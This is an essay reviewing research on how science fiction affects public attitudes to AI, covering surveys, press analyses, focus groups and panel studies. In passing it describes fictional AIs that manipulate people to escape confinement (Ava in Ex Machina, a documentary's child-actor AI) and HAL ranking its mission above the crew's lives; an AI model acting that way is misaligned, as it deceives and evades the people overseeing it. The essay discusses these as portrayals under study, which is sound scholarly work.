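It is hard to tell from someone's fear of AI which story, if any, she has in mind. Cave, Coughlan and Dihal (2019), in *Scary Robots*, tried to find out by presenting eight common stories about AI to a sample of 1,078 people chosen to represent the UK. The stories came from a scheme of four hopes and four matching fears that Cave and Dihal had found in English-language writing and film. The 85% of respondents who had heard of AI said which stories they had come across "in the media or in conversation", then rated each story from 1 (concerned) to 10 (excited) and rated how likely it was to come true. In the table, scores of 1 to 3 count as concerned and scores of 8 to 10 as excited or likely.

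| What AI might do | Had heard of it | Concerned | Excited | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make daily life easier | 53% | 13% | 29% | 48% |
| Let people live forever | 19% | 21% | 25% | 19% |
| Become the perfect friend | 16% | 30% | 11% | 18% |
| Provide smarter weapons | 30% | 34% | 17% | 42% |
| Make people more machine than human | 13% | 38% | 8% | 12% |
| Make computers more powerful than people | 44% | 45% | 7% | 30% |
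| Lead people to prefer AI's company to other people's | 20% | 51% | 8% | 18% |
| Make people over-reliant on machines and replace them in jobs and relationships | 55% | 51% | 8% | 35% |

Only two of the eight ideas, an easier life and a longer one, excited more people than they worried. Even the perfect friend, which the researchers had meant as a hope, caused more concern than excitement. This seems to support the claim that fiction taught people to fear computers. But if stories of rebellion were the main source of that fear, computers becoming more powerful than people should have been the top concern. It came a close third, behind the prospect of people preferring AI's company and that of over-reliance and replacement.

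The Terminator is also an odd source for a fear of over-reliance. That fear is closer to Forster's *The Machine Stops*, and it overlaps with the overtrust that the other camp blames on fiction. Cave and colleagues admit that they worded this item too broadly, since they had meant it to be mainly about jobs. As a result, nobody can tell whether respondents were worried about their wages, their friendships or their dependence on machines.

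Thirty-five years after *The Terminator*, fewer than half of those surveyed said they had heard that computers might become more powerful than people. People of lower social status were less likely to have heard this (39%) than those of higher status (47%). This surprised the researchers, because tabloid newspapers often put a picture of the Terminator next to even harmless stories about AI.

Sartori and Bocca (2022), in *Minding the gap(s)*, asked 5,391 students and staff of the University of Bologna about similar stories. The sample does not represent Italy, since 77% were under thirty. In the survey, 90% of women and 81% of men were concerned about computers so powerful and autonomous that they no longer need human control. These figures are much higher than the British ones, probably because the published results class everyone as either concerned or excited. As in Britain, more people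 (97% of women and 91% of men) worried about preferring AI to human company.

Few respondents expected the machines to break free soon. Sartori and Bocca write that three in ten thought it likely within fifteen years, but their table gives 29% of women and 18% of men, which works out at about 24% overall. Among people with no training in computing, 88% were concerned about this scenario and 27% thought it likely, compared with 83% and 19% of computing graduates. Ignorance of how computers work therefore can't explain most of the fear.

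About four in five of the same people had a quite or very positive opinion of robots, and about as many had one of AI. Since about 86% of the sample was concerned about computers escaping control, at least two-thirds must have held both views. People can fear an uprising and still welcome the machines they have, so that fear is a poor measure of undertrust. A better measure would be how much people rely on particular machines, which none of these surveys recorded.

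Neither team asked about viewing habits. Sartori and Bocca argue that Hollywood does much to shape opinion, and suggest that the youngest respondents may have worried slightly more about the frightening scenarios because they grew up with series such as *Black Mirror*. But these young respondents also thought the scenarios less likely than the oldest respondents did.

In the British survey, Cave and colleagues asked people to describe AI to a friend. Of the 622 who answered, only 14 mentioned fiction. The work named most often was Steven Spielberg's *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*, whose title is the phrase they had been asked to explain. It had six mentions, and *The Terminator* had two. People may not name the source of an idea even when they have one, but the films did not come readily to mind for many respondents.

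### Thirty years of newspaper coverage

A single survey cannot show whether fear grew as the stories accumulated. In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2016) searched more than three million *New York Times* articles published from 1986 to 2016 and extracted over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots. They paid three people to rate how optimistic each paragraph was and to mark which hopes and concerns from a list it expressed.

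Optimistic articles about AI outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the period. But the share of AI articles that expressed a fear of losing control of the technology more than tripled between the 1980s and the most recent years. The researchers' examples of this fear were Skynet and *Ex Machina*.

This rise is hard to link to fiction. *The Terminator* came out two years before the period began, and the paper's use of "science fiction" as a keyword for articles about AI peaked in the early 1990s, long before the fear of losing control became common. But Fast and Horvitz also report that discussion of AI's role in fiction grew over the thirty years, so their two measures of fiction conflict.

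The articles they quote suggest a more immediate cause. One from 2009 reports that computer scientists alarmed by progress in the field were debating limits on research, and another from 2015 describes the worries of Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking. By then, readers were hearing about the danger from scientists and businessmen, regardless of what those people had watched when they were young.

The counts are also small. The 8,000 paragraphs contained 231 mentions of losing control, fewer than eight a year, and a mention counted even if only one of the three raters saw it. When the researchers checked this rule on military uses of AI, about a fifth of the paragraphs it picked out did not express the concern. But they found a similar rise on Reddit between 2010 and 2015, so the trend was probably not limited to one newspaper.

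Opinion polls from the same years found plenty of fear. Robohub's *Survey shows public attitude towards robotics generally positive, but evokes mixed feelings* (2016) reports a British Science Association poll in which 36% of Britons thought AI threatened humanity's long-term survival and 60% expected it to reduce the number of jobs within ten years. Kelley, Moessner and colleagues (2020) surveyed 10,005 people in eight countries for *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic*, whose title lists the four most common feelings about AI. Each feeling was more common in some countries than in others. Films such as *The Terminator* were shown around the world, so if they caused the worry, something else must explain why it varied between countries.

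### Bodies, malice and minds

The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018), written with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge, states the second claim most fully. It draws on four workshops with more than 150 scientists, literary scholars, journalists and others, so it records informed opinion rather than reviewing experiments.

The report explains why stories about AI have so much in common. Film and television need characters the audience can see, and the easiest way to put a thinking machine into a human drama is to have an actor play it. Stories also need conflict, and a world in which nothing goes wrong makes a dull one. Studios prefer to finance films that resemble earlier successes, which helps explain why there were so many Terminator films. Newspapers short of time and money then reuse the same images, and British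 newspapers usually illustrated articles on AI safety with the Terminator.

According to the Royal Society, attention to humanoid robots could overshadow existing problems such as weak digital infrastructure, biased or inaccurate decisions, and the loss of privacy, which are harder to turn into a gripping story. It adds that false fears might also lead people to reject beneficial technology and governments to spend time regulating the wrong things.

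A computer system can do harm that a viewer of *The Terminator* would not think to look for. Suppose a council uses a program to screen 10,000 benefit claims, of which 200 are fraudulent. The program catches 90% of the fraudulent claims, or 180, and wrongly flags 5% of the 9,800 honest ones, or 490. Of the 670 claims it flags, 73% are honest. A citizen worried about a machine rebellion would ask whether the program has aims of its own and whether anyone can switch it off, and the answers would reassure her. She would discover the problem only if she asked how often the program is wrong, about whom, and who decided that this error rate was acceptable.

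Hermann (2021), in *Artificial intelligence in fiction*, makes a similar argument from film criticism. In her view, the real risks are "the scoring, nudging, discrimination, exploitation, and surveillance" of people by governments and companies. Writers give fictional AI desires because dramas need characters who have them. In *Ex Machina* (2015), a robot, Ava, charms a young programmer into helping her escape from her inventor. One of the film's scientific advisers admired it for making audiences argue about whether Ava is conscious. Hermann thinks this is the wrong argument to have, and writes that people should worry less about a conscious machine manipulating them for its own ends than about unseen software manipulating them for somebody else's.

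She borrows the term "sociotechnical blindness" from the philosophers Johnson and Verdicchio. It refers to the habit of forgetting the people who build, set up, monitor and profit from an AI system. A story in which the machine has a will of its own encourages this habit, because the machine itself seems responsible for whatever happens.

Hermann criticizes educators more than film-makers. In one documentary meant to explain machine consciousness, a child actor plays an AI that tries to trick a researcher into letting it out of its cage. Hermann thinks viewers of a film marketed as science are more likely than viewers of *Ex Machina*, who expect a drama, to believe that a machine with a child's face and a will to survive represents the real technology.

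For *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022) interviewed 25 academics in the summer of 2020 and found broad agreement that the dominant stories about AI mislead the public. The experts mentioned *The Terminator* most often, followed by HAL. Several pointed out that programmers and operators are often invisible in such films. One suggested testing any story about AI by replacing the word "AI" with "software" and seeing whether the story still makes sense.

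Another expert applied a similar test to HAL. HAL ranked the mission above the lives of the crew, which in software terms is "an error of specification", meaning that somebody wrote down the wrong goal. On this view, the most famous treacherous computer has an ordinary design fault, and its makers are to blame. In Lee and See's terms for trust, an engineer sees a bad process where audiences see a bad purpose.

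These interviews are evidence of what academics believe about the public, as Chubb and colleagues acknowledge. Some of the confident claims about AI's limits have also dated. One interviewee dismissed the idea that AI could substitute for people as "absolute nonsense", and the Royal Society described much of what the stories show as decades if not centuries away. AI systems have since taken on a great deal of work that only people could do in 2020. This makes present-day errors and bias more important, but it also makes questions about what a very capable machine might do harder to dismiss.

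### What people worry about when asked

If the second claim is right, people should fear robots more than decision-making software, and a 2017 survey for the Royal Society found something like this. According to Nextgov's *People Are Scared of Artificial Intelligence For All the Wrong Reasons* (2017), Britons were more frightened of AI in household devices and self-driving cars than of AI that predicts crime or diagnoses disease. Machines that move about seemed scarier, even though errors in policing and medicine can ruin lives.

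The headline is unfair to the respondents, though. A self-driving car that makes a mistake can kill its passenger within seconds, whereas a doctor may catch a mistaken diagnosis. Most people also expect to ride in cars but not to be suspects in a police investigation. Their answers could reflect a sensible estimate of their own risks rather than the influence of films.

The descriptions Cave and colleagues collected give the claim some further support. A quarter of them mentioned robots, and the researchers worry that people who picture AI as a robot will think about killing machines instead of biased algorithms. But 42% gave a plausible account of computers performing mental tasks such as learning or making decisions. About 8% expressed anxiety unprompted, often in a single word such as "scary" or "creepy".

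Answers to another question in the same survey count against the idea that fiction has blinded people to the institutions behind AI. About 62% of respondents disagreed that they could influence how AI develops. When asked why, many blamed companies that would go ahead regardless, politicians who never listen, or scientists who don't consult the public. One complained that governments were too weak to rein in "the maniacs creating Artificial Intelligence".

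Worry about jobs comes up repeatedly, and it fits neither side of the argument neatly. Employers decide whether to replace workers with machines, so a job lost this way is neither an error nor a betrayal by the machine. ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI* reports a recent King's College London survey in which the public was worried about work, especially entry-level jobs, and one person in five thought AI would lead to civil unrest. Two-thirds wanted close regulation of AI companies even if it slowed development, and more than half supported taxing firms that replace workers with AI. People who thought of AI mainly as a hostile robot would have little reason to support such a tax.

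Neither the British nor the Bologna list of stories included a wrong or biased decision or a leak of personal data, so respondents could not have ranked error above rebellion. The surveys therefore show which of fiction's fears people share, but provide little evidence of whether those fears displace others.

Even the experts were not consistent about this. Most of those Chubb and colleagues interviewed thought surveillance and privacy would be foremost in people's minds when they thought about AI. If they were right, killer robots had not distracted the public from one of the problems that the second claim says people overlook.

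### Whether the stories are all alike

Both claims assume that fiction keeps telling the same story. Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues (2022), in *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction*, worked with Japanese critics and writers to choose 115 fictional AIs, scored them on features such as learning, language and human shape, and used statistics to group those that resembled each other. They found four types:

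- 46 humanlike characters, such as Osamu Tezuka's robot boy Astro Boy
- 26 "buddies" that work alongside people, among them HAL
- 25 systems that act as infrastructure, such as Skynet
- 18 simple machines with little intelligence or awareness.

Most of these AIs were fairly friendly. The researchers scored each AI's friendliness towards people, and the average across all 115 works out at about 0.73, where 1 appears to be the friendliest score. The group averages run from 0.56 for the buddies to 0.84 for the humanlike characters. The simple machines are especially relevant to the second claim because they cannot adapt, and Osawa and colleagues note that their inflexibility often damages the society around them. So fiction contains machines that do harm without malice or consciousness, much as a badly designed benefits program does.

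But the way the researchers chose the sample limits what it can prove. The experts looked for variety, so they were bound to find it. They kept only the original when several AIs were similar, so Skynet and a hundred imitations would have counted as one AI. Cultivation, however, depends on how often audiences meet each type. The sample also contained 93 novels and only seven films, and nearly half of the works came from Japan.

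Hermann cites a survey that gives more direct evidence of what audiences know. In 2019 the German Informatics Society asked a representative sample of Germans to name the best-known fictional AIs. The top answers were the Terminator, R2-D2 from *Star Wars*, the talking car KITT from *Knight Rider*, Data from *Star Trek*, Agent Smith from *The Matrix* and Sonny from *I, Robot*. Hermann uses the list to show that famous AIs are humanlike or have superhuman powers, which supports the second claim. The list supports the first claim less, because R2-D2, KITT, Data and Sonny all side with the heroes, and even the Terminator protects people in the second film.

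Friendly characters may still be less influential than hostile ones, because people remember threats more easily than favours. One academic interviewed wondered how people would feel about AI if their first story about it had been *WALL-E* (2008), in which a small robot tidies up the rubbish humanity left behind. The same academic said that fictional AIs in Japan "are generally not murderous".

### Whether one fear drives out another

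The second claim holds only if people fear rebellion and that fear reduces their concern about error and bias. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this idea in three survey experiments, published in *PNAS* in 2025. They showed people news headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, about its immediate effects on society, or about its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made readers more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. Overall, people worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

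This is good evidence against a simple version of the claim, in which people have a fixed amount of concern and use it up on killer robots. But the experiment used headlines, not fiction, and a headline takes seconds to read. A lifetime of films might affect what people picture when they hear "AI" as well as how much they worry, and a brief experiment would be unlikely to detect that.

Crowding out could also happen in parliaments and newspapers. A survey respondent can say that she is very concerned about both extinction and biased hiring software, but parliaments have limited time and newspapers have limited space, so one subject can displace another even if voters care about both. The Royal Society was thinking of public debate and regulation as much as private opinion. It also noted that extreme fears might have a benefit, since some of its workshop participants thought that dread of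 nuclear power had helped make nuclear engineers take safety seriously.

Several critics of the rebellion story want better stories rather than fewer. In *What can science fiction tell us about the future of artificial intelligence*, Hudson, Finn and Wylie (2023) contrast the killer robot with the likely near-term effects of automation, and look for help with policy in almost 100 recent works of science fiction. *From Monsters to Mazes* (2024) proposes replacing *Frankenstein* with Kafka's *The Trial* as the model for thinking about AI. In *The Trial*, a court prosecutes a man without ever telling him the charge, a situation that someone wrongly flagged by a benefits program would probably recognise.

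Familiar films may already contain the better story about reliability. Hermann quotes a reading of HAL as a metaphor for organisations that cannot admit their flaws and blame "human error" instead. A viewer who understood *2001* this way would have learned to be suspicious of any manufacturer that claims a perfect record. None of these surveys included a question about how people interpreted HAL.

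## The view that people quote fiction without being led by it

Someone who calls a chatbot "HAL" may have learned from *2001* to fear it, or may have disliked it already and wanted a name that everyone would recognise. Sceptics think people usually cite a film after they have made up their minds, and that their opinions depend more on the news, their own experience and who they think will profit from a technology than on fiction.

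The most detailed evidence for this view concerns technologies other than computers. Hughes and Kitzinger (2008), in *Science fiction fears?*, ran 20 focus groups in England and Wales with 133 people, and interviewed 45 of them again by telephone. Most groups discussed genetically modified (GM) crops, stem cell research and cloning, and nanotechnology, which is engineering on the scale of atoms and molecules. Participants named more than 40 books and films, and about half the groups brought up Frankenstein without prompting. Hughes and Kitzinger looked at how participants used each reference, because a simple count would suggest that fiction had strongly influenced them.

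### What people do with a film title

Many references were shorthand, such as "Frankenstein", which could stand for arrogant scientists or for meddling with nature. Other people used fiction to make fun of a fear. One woman said the phrase "Franken foods" made her laugh because it suggested monster carrots chasing people down the street. Another had heard parts of a novel in which tiny robots try to break into a car, and wondered why they didn't go in through the air vent. Two people had seen *The Boys from Brazil*, in which a rogue scientist tries to produce another Hitler, and found it reassuring because the cloned boy was not fundamentally evil.

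Films helped participants imagine how people might misuse a technology, but when participants thought a frightening story might come true, they cited real events as reasons. They mentioned medical disasters such as thalidomide, a drug that caused birth defects, as well as the nuclear bomb and government secrecy over the invasion of Iraq.

The three technologies also make a useful comparison. For the same project, Hughes, Kitzinger and Murdock counted references to fiction in British national newspapers from January to June 2004 (*Media Discourses and Framing of Risk*, 2008).

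| Technology | Newspaper articles | Share that mentioned fiction | Fiction in the focus groups | Concern in the focus groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology | 39 | 26% | Often the first or only source people recalled | Lowest |
| Human genetics, including cloning | 279 | 13% | Many titles, but news was the main source | In between |
| GM crops | 323 | 9% | Very little, even when the researchers asked | Highest |

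People worried most about GM crops. If films were the main cause of fear, they should have worried most about nanotechnology, which many of them knew only from films and television. When the researchers pressed them for stories about modified plants, they offered little more than a few mentions of *The Day of the Triffids* and, in three groups, *Jack and the Beanstalk*. They objected that big companies were imposing GM food on the public for profit, and they wanted to know what they were eating. News coverage may explain more of the difference than fiction does, since 62% of the articles on human genetics mentioned medical benefits, compared with 6% of those on GM crops.

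This comparison shows that people can worry about a technology without being influenced by fiction, and that they don't always worry about one that appears often in fiction. It does not show that fiction has no effect, because the three technologies differ in many other ways. Food is familiar to everyone, for example, while many participants could not say what nanotechnology was, which would limit how much they feared it. The newspaper percentages are also based on small numbers. About ten articles on nanotechnology mentioned fiction, compared with about 29 on GM crops.

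Only one of the 20 groups fit the stereotype of a public misled by films. Its members had never heard of stem cell research and guessed that it involved plant stems. They assumed that a human clone would be the same age as the original, think the same thoughts and blink at the same time. After the researcher explained the science, they concluded that films had misled them and asked for scientists to educate them. Their responses fit Lee and See's point that general expectations matter most when people have little other information.

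Participants took the hopeful parts of fiction more seriously than the frightening ones. Several pointed out that *Star Trek* had shown flip phones long before anyone owned one. One young woman described the film *I, Robot* as "robots taking over and everything gone digital", but the self-parking car appealed to her, and others in her group were just as keen.

This complicates the sceptics' case. If people laugh at the killer nanobots but believe in the self-parking car, fiction may still be influencing their expectations through its gadgets. Gadgets in films usually work, so the result would be closer to overtrust than fear. But fiction was not the only source of optimism. Many participants believed that stem cell research had already produced face and limb transplants, a mistake that Hughes and Kitzinger link to news reports and scientists' promises.

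People's accounts of what has influenced them are also unreliable. Most participants said that frightening films did not affect them but readily believed that such films affected children or less mature viewers. Hughes and Kitzinger warn that people may say this partly to appear sensible. They point out that people often say they don't believe the newspapers and then use newspaper stories to support their arguments.

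### The sci-fi alibi

The evidence that fiction frightens people is weak, but many experts believe that it does. Kitzinger (2010) suggests a reason in *Questioning the sci-fi alibi*, which examined interviews with scientists and policy-makers, official documents and media reports. She argues that blaming fiction is useful to people who want to promote a technology, because it lets them explain public worry without answering it. She calls this the "sci-fi alibi".

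Suppose a hospital wants software to decide which patients a doctor should see first. At a public meeting, a man objects that this would be like putting HAL in charge of the ward. The hospital's spokesman could use the alibi as follows:

1. He says the man is worried because he has seen *2001*.
2. He points out that HAL is not real, so the worry has no basis.
3. He concludes that the public needs better information about the software, and that the hospital does not need to change its plans.

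The man may have wanted to know how often the software puts a dying patient at the back of the queue, and whether a nurse can overrule it. The spokesman has answered neither question. Even if the man's worry came entirely from *2001*, that would not show that the software is safe.

Experts who use the alibi often apply a double standard. In *A sci-fi MI- és robotképeinek társadalmi hatása*, a Hungarian review of research on fictional AI and robots, Pintér (2026) explains that many scientists think science fiction misleads the public but inspires scientists and engineers. That might be true if experts were better than the public at separating good ideas from bad ones, but that would need evidence. According to Kitzinger, the alibi reinforces the assumption that only scientists see the future correctly.

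Researchers have often claimed, without studying the public, that fiction influences public attitudes. Hughes and Kitzinger mention a 1999 article that concluded fiction had changed attitudes to cloning but included no research with members of the public. They also describe a journal's special issue on how people perceive science in fiction, in which none of the ten articles was about audiences.

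References to fiction can even make a worry look silly. One fear about nanotechnology was of "grey goo", a mass of nanobots that copy themselves until they overrun the world. Hughes, Kitzinger and Murdock found that newspaper journalists often mentioned fiction to mock such fears, as in the *Times* headline "Grey-goo fears 'just fiction'". Policy-makers, however, told the researchers that science fiction such as the grey goo story was an obstacle to innovation.

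The same thing can happen with AI. Heffernan argues that the idea of AI as an existential risk came from fiction, and people could use that argument as an excuse not to examine the risk. The Royal Society is concerned that false fears might turn people against useful technology, and that concern could also become an excuse if nobody checked whether the fears were false.

Still, Kitzinger's argument is mainly about how people use the claim that fiction causes fear. Scientists may find the claim convenient, but it may also be true. Rejecting it because it suits them would mean judging an idea by its source, as the hospital's spokesman did.

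### What Americans believe about AI on screen

*Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (Nader, Toprac and colleagues, 2022) deals directly with American audiences and AI. The researchers first showed clips from films such as *Terminator 2*, *2001* and *Her* to focus groups of students and staff at the University of Texas at Austin, and used the discussions to write survey questions. In spring 2020 they put these questions to 1,222 people across the United States, with quotas for age, education and gender.

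When the survey asked people to describe AI in one word, 36.7% thought of robots or androids and 20.4% of technology that already existed, such as computers or speech recognition. Another 11.0% described a future technology, often by naming a fictional machine such as R2-D2 or HAL 9000. Direct references to fiction were therefore fairly rare. "Robot" is harder to interpret because it could mean an arm in a car factory or a character in *Star Wars*.

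The respondents did not simply repeat film plots. About 51% said AI could replace human jobs and 44% that it could run surveillance on people, but only 19% said it could take over the world and 7% that it could feel emotions. People who got information about AI from entertainment were no more likely than others to say it could take over. This supports the sceptics, but only if people know where their ideas came from.

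Respondents also judged some portrayals more realistic than others. *Black Mirror*, a television series about the dangers of technology, ranked highest of the survey's 15 titles, with 56.9% calling its portrayal of AI realistic. *Her* was second with 54.2%. The figure was 43.8% for *2001* and 35.1% for the *Terminator* films, so HAL seemed more believable than Skynet. But *Black Mirror* tells a different story in each episode, and respondents weren't asked which ones they had in mind.

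Nader and colleagues report a stronger link between thinking that entertainment shows AI realistically and believing that AI could take over the world. In their published counts, 24% of people who thought the portrayals were realistic held this belief, compared with 19% of those who did not, a difference that chance could easily produce in groups of 455 and 175 people. They report the difference as statistically significant, perhaps because their test also included people who were undecided about realism.

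Other differences between the two groups were larger. Among people who found AI on screen realistic, 54% said AI could replace jobs and 45% said it could carry out surveillance. Among those who found it unrealistic, the figures were 69% and 59%. This could mean that viewers who find films realistic overlook the harms that films leave out, as Hermann and the Royal Society fear. It could also mean that people who already worry about jobs and surveillance find films about robot uprisings and love affairs unrealistic. Each person took the survey only once, so the results don't show which belief came first.

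In real disputes, too, it is hard to tell whether fiction caused people's opinions or only gave them a way to express them. Nader and colleagues describe how the New York police acquired a robotic dog in 2020, which reminded many residents of the machines that hunt people in the *Black Mirror* episode "Metalhead". City council members mentioned the resemblance when they criticised the police, who cancelled the contract in April 2021. The episode may have made people afraid of the robot, or they may have already objected to the police having such a machine and mentioned "Metalhead" because it was the quickest way to say so.

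### The imagination gap

Sceptics have mostly asked whether people believe science fiction. Vicsek and Pinter (2026), in *Envisioning AI futures*, suggest that it might matter even to people who don't believe it. They interviewed 60 undergraduates in Budapest aged 19 to 23, half in 2021–22 and half in 2024–25. None were studying science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and only 15 said they liked science fiction. The interviewers asked each student to imagine a very bad future with AI and robots and a very good one, however unlikely, and separately asked what the student expected to happen.

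The students easily described bad futures, such as robot uprisings, rule by machines, and people with nothing useful left to do. Many thought first of *The Terminator*. About a third of the sample sometimes gave a well-known title instead of a description, as in one student's whole answer, "Like the Matrix!"

Most students gave short or general answers about good futures, such as better health care, smart homes and robots that do the washing-up, and rarely mentioned a positive example from fiction. More than half said the bad future was easier to imagine. Vicsek and Pinter call this difference an "imagination gap" and attribute it to a culture with many stories about AI going wrong and few about it going right.

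The students' expectations were much less dramatic. Most thought films exaggerated real problems. Only two called science fiction highly realistic, and six called it entirely unrealistic. They generally thought the worst outcomes were improbable and 100 to 200 years away. A few had become more favourable to AI because they found the films too negative. These interviews therefore support the sceptics on the question of belief.

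Vicsek and Pinter also report that 50 of the 60 students mentioned science fiction without prompting. Eight said it had not influenced them, but seven of those eight brought it up anyway. A sceptic could reply that people who use films as shorthand would also mention them. The gap is stronger evidence of influence, because students who only used film titles to label their own ideas should have been able to describe a good future without them.

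However, disasters may be easier to describe regardless of what people have watched, because a single event, such as a robot attack, can ruin a society, while a good society needs many things to go right at once. To test this, researchers could ask the same questions about GM crops, for which British focus groups could hardly name any fiction. If people still found the bad future much easier to describe, a shortage of hopeful films would not be the main reason. Sixty students in one city are also too few to show how common the gap is.

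In the futures that Vicsek and Pinter quote, machines either oppress people or do the housework without trouble. None of the quoted students describes a useful machine that gives a wrong answer one time in twenty. This may be the more important gap for machine reliability, because people need to be able to picture such a machine to calibrate their trust. Immediate problems such as misinformation and unfair decisions came up more often in the second round of interviews, after many students had used ChatGPT.

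Vicsek and Pinter add that people may use the sci-fi alibi on themselves, dismissing a real danger because it sounds like the plot of a film.

### Few experiments and no long-term studies

Pintér wrote the Hungarian review, which covers English-language research published up to 2025, as background to these interviews. Pintér concludes that science fiction gives people a frame of reference for thinking about AI, but that its effects depend heavily on their circumstances, including the news they follow and the people they talk to. Many papers that mention an effect on the public actually study the films themselves or experts' opinions.

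Pintér found few experiments that directly measured whether watching science fiction changes attitudes. Interviews and focus groups can show how people use the name HAL, but not what they would think of computers if they had never heard of it. To find that out, researchers need to vary what people watch and compare their views afterwards.

Testing cultivation would mean following the same people for years and recording both what they watch and how they treat real machines. Pintér found no such studies.

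## Does watching science fiction change attitudes to machines?

Few researchers have measured whether science fiction changes people's views of machines, and their results conflict. In the Chapman survey, people who watched more science fiction were slightly more afraid of robots and AI. In a smaller survey, people who had seen more robot films had a better opinion of robots. Students who watched a whole film about a robot felt they understood robots better, but were not clearly more willing to use one.

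Asking people whether science fiction has influenced them doesn't settle whether it has. In *A Survey of Beliefs and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Santos, Silva and colleagues, 2023), 113 of 121 respondents said that science fiction had influenced their view of AI at least a little. But the researchers had looked for respondents on Reddit forums about science fiction and AI, and then among their own contacts, and 41 respondents had doctorates. The respondents were also guessing, because they couldn't know what they would have thought of AI without science fiction.

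### Why a correlation is not enough

Suppose a survey shows that people who watch a lot of science fiction are more afraid of robots. The films may have frightened them, or they may have been afraid already and watched the films because they were drawn to what scared them. A third trait may also explain both. Anxious people, for example, might spend more evenings at home watching television and also worry more about robots.

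A third trait can create a large difference between viewers and non-viewers even if the films have no effect on anyone. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people, half are keen on technology. Of the keen half, 80% watch science fiction and 70% support developing AI. Of the other half, 20% watch science fiction and 50% support developing AI. Within each half, viewers and non-viewers are equally likely to support it.

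There are then 500 viewers, 400 keen on technology and 100 not. Of these viewers, 330 (66%) support AI, compared with 270 (54%) of the 500 non-viewers. A researcher who knew only what people watched and what they thought of AI would find a gap of 12 percentage points and might attribute it to the films.

American researchers found a gap of the same size in March 2020. According to the University of Delaware's *New survey finds science fiction one of many factors impacting views* (2020), 67% of frequent science fiction viewers favoured developing AI, compared with 55% of people who didn't watch it. In *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues analysed the same survey and found no significant relationship between viewing science fiction and support for AI after controlling for sex, education, income, religious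 attendance, deference to scientists and several other traits.

This kind of adjustment can only account for traits that researchers have measured, and it can accidentally remove a real effect. If *Star Trek* makes a teenager respect scientists, and that respect makes her support AI, then comparing her only with people who respect scientists as much as she does will hide the show's effect.

A cross-sectional survey, in which researchers question each person once, usually can't show whether the viewing or the opinion came first. In a panel study, researchers question the same people again later. If viewing in March is associated with a change of opinion by September, the September opinion can't have caused the March viewing, although another trait could still have caused both.

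In an experiment, researchers randomly assign what people watch. The groups then differ only by chance in their tastes and traits, so a large enough difference in attitudes afterwards must come from what they watched. But this shows only the effect of what the researchers assigned. If they randomly assign pictures to people who have watched films for thirty years, they can measure the effect of the pictures but not of those films.

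### Fans who like robots

Riek, Adams and Robinson (2011), in *Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes Towards Them*, asked 287 people which of 12 films with robot characters they had seen. The researchers classed half the films as portraying robots positively and half as portraying them negatively. Participants also filled in a standard questionnaire about negative attitudes to interacting with robots, robots' influence on society and robots' emotions.

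People who had seen more of the films had less negative attitudes, with a correlation of −0.28. This relationship is much stronger than the one in the Chapman survey, and in the opposite direction. Still, the number of films seen accounted for only about 8% of the variation in attitudes.

When the researchers looked at each film separately, three had a significant relationship with attitudes: *Bicentennial Man*, *Moon* and *WALL-E*. People who had seen these films were more positive, and the researchers had classed all three as friendly to robots. *The Terminator* and *2001* had no significant relationship with attitudes.

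The sample was far from typical. Riek and colleagues recruited 132 participants at a Secret Cinema event in London, where people buy tickets without knowing which film they will see, and dress up to attend. The film was *Blade Runner*, and these participants answered the survey just before entering a room with a real robot. The other 155 took part online, after seeing notices on sites such as Facebook or hearing about the survey from others.

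Riek and colleagues suggest that seeing robots on screen may make people like them, much as contact with members of another social group can reduce prejudice. They also acknowledge that people who enjoy science fiction are probably already interested in technology. Their survey can't distinguish between these explanations, and people who already like robots are also more likely to choose films about them, such as *WALL-E*.

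In a February 2024 survey of 1,015 American adults, people who watched more science fiction tended to be more supportive of two technologies that don't exist yet, mind uploading (copying a person's mind into a computer) and terraforming (making another planet fit for people to live on). Respondents rated their support from 0 to 4 and chose one of four levels of science fiction viewing, from less than a few times a month to nearly every day. Each step up in viewing went with 0.31 points more support for mind uploading and 0.16 points more for terraforming, after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, education, news habits and other traits.

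Science fiction fans were more supportive of mind uploading even though fiction often shows it going horribly wrong. In one episode of *Black Mirror*, a man keeps uploaded minds imprisoned as servants. This is evidence against the assumption that viewers adopt the moral of a story. Perhaps a frightening film can still make a technology seem exciting, or at least possible.

It is also unlikely that many people choose films because of their opinions on terraforming, so reverse causation is less of a worry here than with fear of robots. A general taste for grand futuristic projects could still explain both viewing and support. People who followed science news were also more supportive, by about 0.4 points per step for each technology.

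The researchers also looked at how immersed viewers felt in science fiction, since readers who are more absorbed in a story tend to adopt its beliefs. More immersed viewers supported terraforming more, and immersion seemed to account for the link between viewing and support. But anyone who watched less than a few times a month automatically scored zero for immersion, so the score was partly a second measure of viewing.

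### A panel in 2020

Unlike these surveys, Brewer and colleagues followed the same people for six months. They surveyed 1,936 American adults, chosen to represent the country, in March 2020, and 1,205 of them again in September and October. Both times they asked whether people supported developing AI, publicly funding AI research, and banning AI altogether. They combined the answers into a score from 0 (strongly opposed to AI) to 4 (strongly supportive).

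How often people watched science fiction in March did not significantly predict how their support for AI changed by the autumn, but how often they followed technology news did. Support changed by about 0.3 points more in AI's favour among people who followed technology news nearly every day than among those who seldom did. News coverage in those months presented AI as social progress more often than as a danger, so Brewer and colleagues think it probably helped persuade people to support AI.

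Viewing did matter in combination with other habits. Among people who followed technology news, those who watched more science fiction became more favourable to AI. Among people who often talked about technology with friends, family or colleagues, those who watched more became less favourable.

If each habit is scored from 0 (less than a few times a month) to 3 (nearly every day), then in the published coefficients one extra step of science fiction viewing goes with a difference of 0.02 in autumn support when news and talk are both 0. That difference rises by 0.06 for each step of news and falls by 0.09 for each step of talk.

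| Follows technology news | Talks about technology | Difference in support per extra step of viewing |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly every day (3) | Rarely (0) | +0.20 |
| Rarely (0) | Nearly every day (3) | −0.25 |
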